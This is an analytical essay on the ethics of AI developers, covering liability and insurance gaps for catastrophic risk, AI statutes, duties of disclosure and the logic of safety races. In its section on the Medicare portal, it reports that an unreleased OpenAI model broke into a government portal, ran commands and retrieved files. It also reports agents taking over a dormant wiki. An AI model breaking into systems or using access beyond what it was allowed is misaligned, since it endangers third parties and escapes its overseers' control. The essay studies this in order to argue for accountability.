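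*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium that matches its risk. A fair premium for the release in the worked case would be $12 billion, and installing the safeguard would reduce it by $1.2 billion. The premium would influence the developer even if the disaster left nobody to compensate. But officials would have to know the probability of the disaster, the same difficulty they face in setting a tax.

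### What insurers will cover

Private insurance could price some of this risk without any new law, but Shavell explains why companies with limited assets buy too little insurance. Much of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on victims, so the company gets little for its money. Compulsory insurance solves this but creates another problem if insurers can't see how careful the company is, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident and pays no higher premium for being careless. Insurers can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but judging an AI developer's internal safety work is closer to Shavell's harder example of judging how well a utility trains its reactor operators.

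Insurers offer very little cover for catastrophic AI risk. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. If each death is valued at $12 million, that would cover four deaths. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, according to the head of the AI insurer Testudo, but nobody sells that much.

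Anthropic likewise warned prospective investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is 1/8,000 of $12 trillion.

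Insurers are also withdrawing cover from ordinary businesses that use AI. The broker Aon estimates in the Hindustan Times article that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither include nor exclude it. Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-year.

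National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a new policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, available from January 2027. Such policies may make everyday accidents more expensive for careless firms. They could also help reduce catastrophic risk if the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests. But an insurer whose loss is capped at $50 million has no financial reason to find out whether the worst case is a hundred deaths or a million.

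### What the statutes require

The European Union has the most demanding rules for developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test such a model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to NDTV, so the maximum fine for a company that size would be at least $1 billion. The threat of such a fine gives developers considerable reason to comply, but a developer that complies pays nothing for the remaining risk.

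A separate EU directive does make manufacturers strictly liable when defective software in products sold from 9 December 2026 causes death, injury or damage to property. Victims must show a defect and a causal link, although courts can presume either in technically difficult cases. It isn't clear that a model counts as defective because a terrorist used it to cause harm. If a company is found liable, it still can't pay more than its assets are worth.

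American statutes require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each developer decides how much risk its framework will accept. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, although the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

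California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, could also have lowered what developers pay. It would have let private bodies certify developers and given the certified ones some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The reduction in risk from strict certification could outweigh the weaker liability, but if certification were lax, developers would gain protection for doing very little. The bill did not pass that year.

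The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls and reviews by an outside auditor, all overseen by a committee of independent directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

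| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Pay, reduce or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Reduce and report |
| EU product liability directive | Covers products sold from 9 December | Pay, if victims prove their case |
| California SB 53 | In force | Report, and follow the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Report, and follow the developer's own framework |
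| California SB 813 | Not passed in 2025 | Could reduce risk, but would weaken the duty to pay |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Reduce and report, by promise |

Congress could still change this. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both chambers in November, its co-author Lori Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). A business leaders' group also wants liability rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). As of 2 December, the United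 States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Whether legislators chose the gap

Under the worked case's assumptions, a developer worth $50 billion can obey all these laws and leave about 99.6 percent of the expected harm unpriced, and a developer worth $1 trillion can leave about 92 percent. The true shares are probably higher, since both figures assume that victims always win and can seize the company's full market value. If the EU's rules lead the developer to install the $100 million safeguard, the expected harm falls from $12 billion to $10.8 billion, but nearly all of the remaining harm is unpriced.

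These percentages measure how weak the financial incentive is. They don't show that the developer has done wrong, because Heath asks firms to reduce a risk only as far as the reduction is worth its cost.

A developer could say that legislators know about the gap and have accepted it, perhaps because they want the benefits of AI or fear that heavier liability would do more harm than good. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that by the 1980s uncertainty about tort liability had left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities struggling to buy any insurance. The developer could conclude that a company that imposes stricter limits on itself replaces a democratic decision with its own judgment.

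In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress openly limited the nuclear industry's liability and set up a fund for victims in exchange. Nobody has done that for AI. Most of the gap between the harm AI could cause and what developers would have to pay comes from general rules much older than the technology, above all the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Legislators never voted on whether AI developers should escape paying for mass death, so they can hardly have chosen that result.

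The record on AI bills is also mixed. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026, a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opponents of such bills may have had good reasons, and both sides campaigned hard. But a bill can fail because one official objects or time runs out, and neither is a judgment that the public should bear the risk.

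SB 53 is more likely to reflect a deliberate choice, because Californian legislators defined catastrophic risk and then mainly required disclosure. That deserves some weight, since it suggests they did not think the state was ready to prescribe particular safeguards. But it would be a poor reason for a developer to omit a safeguard that is cheap and effective. On Heath's view, a duty doesn't disappear because legislators can't word or enforce it as a law. Californian legislators also can't accept the risk on behalf of a farmer in Kenya, who is exposed to it but has no vote in California.

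## How to check what developers know and do not disclose

Courts, insurers and regulators can charge a developer for a risk only if they know about it, and much of the evidence is in the developer's test results and incident logs. Under Heath's rule, firms must not create or exploit information asymmetries.

### Why hidden information makes a market fail

The standard explanation comes from the economist George Akerlof, whose 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* used the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars on offer are good and half are bad, and only the owners know which. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers realize this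 they will pay at most $4,000. Even though nobody has lied, $2,000 in value is lost for each good car that stays with its owner.

With AI models, hidden information is more likely to lead developers to omit safeguards than to stop sales. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 per customer and is worth $15 to each customer. If customers can't check which developers have installed it, they won't pay any developer extra for it. A developer that installs it anyway loses $10 per customer, so customers go without a safeguard they would have paid for.

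Buyers can sometimes infer a product's quality from a seller's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 articles that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, and buyers know this, the best sellers will publish the proof. The next best will follow so that buyers don't assume they are worse, and eventually only the worst will stay silent. But this inference fails when outsiders don't know which tests a developer has run, because a silent developer may just have no results to report.

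### Whom the duty protects

Customers have the clearest claim to disclosure. Heath's 2023 wording leaves open whether a developer may sell a model without mentioning its faults. But a developer surely exploits a customer's ignorance if it hides a fault that would have led the customer to refuse the deal, pay less or use the model differently. A bank that plans to give an AI agent its client files needs to know whether the agent posted files online during tests. The developer doesn't need to tell the bank about faults that wouldn't affect its decisions, such as misquoted poems.

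Investors and insurers also make deals with the developer, so the duty covers them too. An investor who hasn't heard about a series of break-ins may pay too much for shares, and an insurer may charge too little for cover. Telling them protects their money but may not protect anyone else. An investor who learns that strangers would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe may even find the shares more attractive. Regulators don't trade with the developer, so Heath's case against misleading them has to rest on his other rules, under which firms should follow the spirit of regulations and not game them.

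Most of the people a catastrophe would endanger have no dealings with the developer. As Heath words it, the rule about information asymmetry doesn't cover them, because there is no deal in which the developer could exploit their ignorance. The externality rule has to cover them instead. It requires disclosure when telling somebody would reduce the expected harm by more than the disclosure costs, for instance when a hospital could repair its systems before a better hacking model comes out. Warning a villager about a pandemic she can't prevent doesn't reduce her risk. The developer owes her that reduction, and it owes information mainly to those who could help achieve it, such as security staff, outside scientists and governments.

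### Four questions about disclosure

An outsider can check a developer's disclosure by asking what it has measured or found out, what it has told anyone else and when, and who needed the information to make a decision. The first question is the hardest to answer because outsiders can't see undisclosed findings, so they have to rely on the developer's documents, outside evaluators and staff.

The main document is the system card or model card, which describes a model's tests and their results. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue for a conclusion about how dangerous a model is. These documents can come out after the model does. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card about six weeks later. Early customers had to decide whether to use the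 models without seeing the cards. OpenAI has also admitted to delays in disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's statement that these disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company had often waited until it had several cases to report, or added them to the system card of a new model.

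Outside evaluators can find what a developer missed or left out, but they need access. In its entry for OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI names METR, Apollo and the American and British AI safety institutes among its testers and promises to report their findings "where possible and relevant", which lets OpenAI judge what is relevant. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement with less room for selective reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own tests on the other's models, with some safeguards switched off, and published what it found. The tests looked for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. But the models were already public, so the findings could not affect their release.

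Employees know the most, but a developer can stop them from talking. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. A company that uses such agreements deliberately creates an information asymmetry. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) now lets staff report concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. This is an improvement, but an internal report only informs managers, who may already know about the problem.

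California's SB 53 also protects some employees who report evidence of catastrophic danger to the authorities. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who finds the same evidence may have no protection under that law. The law also does not protect anyone who goes to the press.

### What the transparency index measures

The best-known independent measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led by researchers at Stanford University. They set 100 indicators covering how a company builds its model, what the model can do and how people use it, and award a point for each one the company's disclosures satisfy. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies submitted reports on themselves for the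 latest edition, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI.

The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though new indicators and a different set of companies may explain some of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or how they reduced them.

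Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. Akerlof's argument would explain this if business customers ask harder questions before they buy. Developers also disclosed more when the researchers asked. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators during that year's assessment. If a request from a university was enough to get this information released, much of the earlier secrecy can't have been necessary.

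A company can score high on the index without disclosing its most dangerous findings, because the index covers many subjects besides safety and gives each indicator the same weight. The index also can't detect when a company knows about an incident and has told nobody.

### OpenAI's model and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to OpenAI's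 account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server, but the company found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal, and OpenAI does not notice |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in while reviewing old test runs |
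| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes reports on six other incidents |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologizes in a public statement |
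| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, tells a parliamentary inquiry that the response was "not good enough" |

OpenAI could not report the break-in before it knew about it, but the 29 days between 12 August and the email are hard to excuse. Services Australia closed the portal on the day it confirmed the flaw, so an email in mid-August might have led it to close the portal about four weeks earlier. Until the portal closed, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese also objected to the use of a public mailbox.

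Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He was right to change his mind, because OpenAI could have kept investigating after it sent the email. Quick notice also seems feasible. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

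Early notices do need correcting, however. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In its statement of 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but officials had already relied on the first version. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials and called the incident "low impact".

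The harm was small, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI still failed in its duty under the externality rule, because earlier notice would have taken almost no effort and removed some of the risk. OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned to hide the break-in. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email, which also shows how completely the agency depended on OpenAI for the information.

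The disclosure framework that OpenAI published on 16 September would not by itself have prevented the delay. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that it set no timetable for large investigations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the track for large investigations is meant particularly for cases involving third parties, which are the cases where outsiders most need prompt news. However, these targets concern publication, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

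Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Regulators also need to know how often such incidents happen, and even a prompt report of each one would leave that out. OpenAI itself warned that its six reports were not evidence of frequency.

### Legitimate secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. If OpenAI had described the Medicare flaw publicly before anyone repaired it, other attackers could have used it. People who find security flaws usually first tell whoever can fix them, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws in other organizations' software to those who maintain it. The risk of further attacks justified delaying public disclosure, but it was also a reason to tell Services Australia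 sooner. The agency wanted secrecy too, and on 18 September its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

The same distinction between audiences applies to dangerous details. A developer that finds its model can help design a pathogen shouldn't publish the instructions the model produced, but it can still report publicly that the model gave substantial help and show the details to government scientists.

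Heath's theory supports trade secrets to some extent, because he wants firms to compete through innovation. If a developer had to publish its training methods, rivals could copy them for free, and the developer would have less reason to invent new ones. This is a good reason for a developer to keep secret how it built a model, but it is rarely a good reason to withhold whether the model broke into a government website.

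One way to recognize concealment is to ask whether the developer would have published a favourable result from the same test. A developer that advertises the safety tests its model passed can't plausibly claim that the ones the model failed are too sensitive to mention. Another is to ask whether the developer's reason for silence has anything to do with harm from publication. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* gives the company's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that the case fits none of the EU code's reporting categories cleanly. But OpenAI's explanation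 amounts to a claim that outsiders would have learned little, which outsiders were better placed to judge.

### Lies that leave the market intact

Mejia and Mass report that Heath, in the chapter on dishonesty in sales in *Ethics for Capitalists*, treats dishonesty as permissible unless it damages trust so badly that buyers and sellers avoid dealing with each other. The market then disappears, as it did for the good cars in Akerlof's example. This view is most plausible for bluffing about price, because a seller who falsely claims that she can't go any lower doesn't mislead the buyer about the goods.

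For claims about safety, the view is too lenient even on efficiency grounds. Suppose a developer falsely tells a hospital that it has tested a system for a dangerous fault. The hospital pays $80,000 for the system, which costs the developer $60,000 to supply. If the hospital knew the truth, the system would be worth only $50,000 to it. The sale therefore wastes $10,000, even if the hospital and everyone else keep buying AI.

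Mejia and Mass object that a lie can be wrong without damaging the market, because it betrays the customer's trust, may exploit her weaker position and may harm her. Their objection also covers lies that waste nothing. The hospital would still have good reason to complain even if it would have bought the same system at the same price anyway and the fault never appeared. This matters especially for AI, because customers who depend on a few developers may keep buying long after they stop trusting them. Anyone checking a developer's disclosures should therefore count a lie about safety as a wrong in itself, whether or not customers leave.

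## How to judge safety cuts made under competitive pressure

A developer that releases a model before finishing its tests may say that its rivals left it no choice. Heath can't dismiss this reason outright, because his theory relies on rivals forcing one another to do things they would rather not do, such as lowering their prices. He has to explain why this pressure makes it acceptable to cut prices but not safety.

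### A price war and a safety race

Suppose two firms each choose whether to hold back or compete harder. If both hold back, each earns 5. If only one competes harder, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. If both compete harder, each earns 4. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 3 more by competing harder, so both do, and each earns 4 instead of 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms can compete harder by cutting prices or by skipping safety tests to release a model sooner. Their profits can be the same in both cases, but the effects on everyone else differ. The table adds invented figures for outsiders, including customers. The figures for skipping tests already include what customers gain from an earlier release.

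| What the firms do | Firms' profits | Effect on outsiders of price cuts | Effect on outsiders of safety cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One competes harder | 8 and 1 | +5 | −10 |
| Both compete harder | 4 and 4 | +10 | −20 |

When both firms compete harder, they lose a combined 2. The price war passes Heath's test for healthy competition because outsiders gain 10, but the safety race fails it because outsiders lose 20.

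Firms face real competitive pressure in both cases. Heath points out that a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations gives other surgeons no reason to do the same, but a firm that shifts its costs onto outsiders puts its rivals at a disadvantage until they do it too. He thinks business ethicists have paid too little attention to this difference.

The table also shows what one firm can achieve alone. If one of two fast firms becomes careful, its profit falls from 4 to 1, but the harm to outsiders falls from 20 to 10. This assumes that each firm adds its own share of the danger. If a single careless release were enough to cause the whole harm of 20, the careful firm would still lose 3 in profit, and outsiders would gain nothing. Much of the disagreement about racing depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

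### Two models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known early model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner gets 1 if its AI is safe, and everyone gets 0 if it isn't. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

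Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.3 in skill, and both know it. If enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing by losing, so it would give up almost all its safety to win. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety at 0.3 or less, which leaves at least a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. The follower then gets 0.3 by losing, and it would be worse off winning because it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

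So the danger increases with enmity, decreases with the size of the lead, and can increase with the number of teams. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about the teams' skills makes the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, an enmity of 1, and skills equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the teams know nobody's skill, including their own, they choose a safety level of 0.5. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one third. The chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how little safety it would have to give up to overtake. This is a reason for developers to be more open about their safeguards than about how close they are to their next breakthrough.

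Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion with a model in which two firms choose when to release a powerful AI system. The first to release takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe would ruin both firms equally. Tan argues that the prospect of even a very large catastrophe would not deter them, because the loss appears in both firms' payoffs and cancels out when a firm compares releasing first with waiting.

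A simplified example that ignores timing shows the cancellation. The prize is worth 100, and releasing the system costs 10. A release has a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 2,000. The firm that releases first expects 90 − 10 − 200, or −120. If it waits and its rival releases, it expects −200. Releasing is better by 80, although both firms would get 0 if neither released. If the catastrophe cost each firm 20,000 instead, the figures would be −1,920 and −2,000, and releasing would still be better by 80.

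Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which firms release at an expected loss. In the example, a firm without rivals would release only if the prize were above about 233, while a firm that expected its rival to release would release for any prize above about 11. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the catastrophe cost 20,000, the first threshold would rise to about 2,233 and the second would stay the same.

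This result assumes that the danger is the same no matter who releases first or how long a firm waits. Suppose the firm's restraint gave its rival time to finish testing, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent. The firm would then lose 100 by waiting, less than the 120 it would lose by releasing. With a catastrophe of 20,000, waiting would be better if it reduced the danger by even half a percentage point. When a firm's caution reduces the danger, a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to be cautious.

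The prize also has to go almost entirely to the winner. If the firms shared it equally, then, leaving aside the catastrophe, the firm in the example would expect 35 from releasing and 45 from letting its rival release, so it would no longer have a reason to be first. Tan recommends sharing the prize equally, together with liability for unsafe releases. So far, second place in AI has been worth a great deal, since several developers earn billions from selling rival models. That could change if one of them made a sudden advance that the others couldn't match.

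Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can sustain mutual restraint once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, whereas his applies once a race is under way and each player expects the other to accelerate. But developers decide again with each new AI model, so they have repeated chances to show restraint and to respond to a rival's.

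### What makes restraint affordable

Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always so valuable. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for regulations to become clear. The race may also have no finish line, in which case developers compete to stay ahead rather than to win outright. They deliberately analyse the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

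Even in that case, it identifies five conditions that make it easier for firms to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, they gain a lot if all of them are careful, they lose little by being careful alone, they gain little by taking advantage of a careful rival, and they all lose a lot if nobody is careful.

The two-firm game shows why trust is not enough. Even a firm certain that its rival would be careful would go fast, because it would earn 8 instead of 5. If customers avoided developers they knew had skipped tests, and going fast against a careful rival therefore earned only 4.5, being careful would be the best response to a careful rival. But a firm that is careful alone would still earn only 1, so it would need to be at least 86 percent sure that its rival would be careful too. If insurance or government contracts raised the earnings from being careful alone to 3, it would need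 to be only about 67 percent sure.

Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and giving companies better reasons to meet safety standards. False beliefs matter because a firm that wrongly assumes its rivals are reckless will race against them, which gives them a reason to race too. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can similarly lead them to act that way.

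A developer can therefore do more than choose between being careful and being fast. It can let outsiders check its safeguards, so that rivals have less reason to fear that they alone are being careful. A developer that has done nothing to make cooperation easier is in a weak position to complain that its rivals won't cooperate.

### "Everyone else is doing it"

A developer that defends its safety cuts by pointing to its rivals could be offering a justification or an excuse. Someone who breaks a car window to rescue a child from the heat is justified, because she did nothing wrong. A witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened her family does something wrong, but we may excuse her, that is, not blame her for it. If competitive pressure justified safety cuts, a developer could keep making them without doing anything wrong, but if pressure only excuses them, the developer still has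 its duty and should stop as soon as it can, and the people it endangers still have a complaint.

Heath holds that other people's violations can at best excuse your own, never justify them. He notes that athletes call retaliation "evening things up", which makes it sound like a right. The phrase is especially misleading for safety cuts, because the strangers who bear the extra risk did not take advantage of the developer.

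Heath returned to the subject in *"But Everyone Else Is Doing It"*, a 2018 article in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*. Silver and Garofalo describe one of its examples in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*. Around 2009, a loophole in American rules rewarded paper mills for burning more fossil fuel. The companies burned more to avoid bankruptcy, although this plainly harmed the environment. Heath excuses firms in such cases only if they have lobbied for a system that would have prevented the wrong. By that standard, a developer that cuts its safety tests because of competition must at least support rules that would stop everyone from cutting them.

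The philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a different limit in 1983. He would excuse a firm that breaks a rule to avoid being the only one to suffer for obeying it, but not a firm that breaks the rule to gain an advantage over those that obey. Heath objects that only the firm's state of mind separates the two cases. Each firm will see its own conduct as defensive and its rivals' as aggressive, "making everyone feel morally entitled to defect". If two developers each cut safety testing because they expect the other to do so, Kavka's limit would excuse both.

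Silver and Garofalo try to make the test more objective. They start from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without protection can't be blamed for breaking moral rules when keeping the rules would make them "prey to others". From this they derive two conditions for excusing a firm that breaks a rule. The firm must have no assurance that others will follow the rules that protect it, and it must need to break the rule to avoid serious damage to its vital interests, such as its survival.

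They argue that managers can rarely meet these conditions. A chief executive whose company falls behind might lose money and status, but in a country with a working legal system and welfare state, competition between firms doesn't threaten what he needs for a decent life. An employee who would lose her job for refusing an order may have the separate excuse of duress.

The company itself could have the excuse only if it were a moral agent whose interests matter in their own right. Silver and Garofalo note that even most philosophers who think companies can be morally responsible wouldn't say they have such interests. This is a serious obstacle, because a developer that goes bankrupt doesn't suffer, and the people who lose money or jobs usually have other protection.

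Even if we grant companies that status, Silver and Garofalo require a firm to show that it would otherwise have suffered a net competitive disadvantage, and that a reasonable management team could not have found a less harmful way to avoid that disadvantage. A developer that skipped a month of tests would have to explain why it couldn't have hired more testers, lowered its prices or released the model only to customers it trusted.

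This test is still too generous. Silver and Garofalo treat a competitive disadvantage as a threat to a firm's vital interests, but a developer can fall from first place to third and remain rich. The test also compares the firm's options with each other, but not the firm's loss with the harm to other people. A safety cut as dangerous as the release in the worked case would have an expected toll of 1,000 lives, which is far more than anyone could reasonably accept to save a company.

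Silver and Garofalo add that the public may have no standing to blame firms, even when the firms have no excuse, because the public set up the competition, benefits from it and would probably behave the same way. This may apply to voters and customers in rich countries, but it hardly applies to a farmer in Kenya who didn't help set up the competition and has gained almost nothing from it. Whether a developer should stop is also a separate question from whether anyone is entitled to blame it.

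Competitors sometimes break the law as well. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes imagines an industry in which obeying a tax law costs more than any firm's profit margin. One large firm stops paying the tax and lowers its price, and the others must do the same or lose money on every sale. They could sue, lobby for enforcement, shame the lawbreaker publicly or cut their other costs, but sometimes none of this will work. Hughes thinks many theories of the duty to obey the law don't settle what the honest firms should do then, because obeying is unfair to them and disobeying is unfair to everyone who still obeys.

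Hughes's own answer depends on the kind of law. Businesses rely on laws that let them use their money and property without interference, so they can't consistently endorse breaking those laws whenever competition is tight. A business must obey them even if it fails as a result. With other kinds of law, Hughes thinks fairness or self-preservation may justify disobedience, whereas Heath allows only an excuse.

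Most of the AI safety cuts at issue are legal, but Hughes's distinction still helps. Safeguards that stop a model from breaking into people's computers protect those people's use of their own property. On his reasoning, a developer should keep these safeguards even if its rivals drop theirs, but it might have more freedom to ignore a reporting rule that every competitor ignores.

Baily (2014), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, rejects Heath's view that competition has its own morality and argues that ordinary morality can accommodate competitive conduct. If he is right, the defence is weaker still, since ordinary morality doesn't permit people to endanger strangers just because others do.

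### "A worse firm would take the lead"

A developer can make a stronger argument by claiming that its safety cuts make the world safer, since a more reckless rival would build the most powerful systems first if the developer slowed down. This is a justification because the developer claims that its choice is the right one for everybody.

Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one are equally likely to lead. The chance of catastrophe is 1 percent if the careful one leads and 3 percent if the reckless one does, which makes 2 percent overall. The careful developer could raise its chance of leading from 50 to 70 percent by shortening its tests.

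| Effect of shortening the tests | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful developer keeps its full tests | 2% |
| Its own risk rises from 1% to 1.5% | 1.95% |
| Its own risk rises from 1% to 2% | 2.3% |
| Its own risk rises to 1.5%, and its rival responds by cutting tests, which raises the rival's risk from 3% to 4% | 2.25% |

The argument works only in the second row, where the cut is small and the rival doesn't respond to it. Even there, the gain is a twentieth of a percentage point, far too small to measure. A developer could easily persuade itself that it was in the second row when it was in the fourth.

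Every developer can also make the same argument, and they can't all be the safest. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began partly because their founders distrusted the companies then in the lead. Each added a competitor, which can increase the danger in Armstrong's model even if every founder was sincere. A developer that relies on this argument should let outsiders compare its safeguards with its rivals' and say in advance how it would use a lead to make AI safer.

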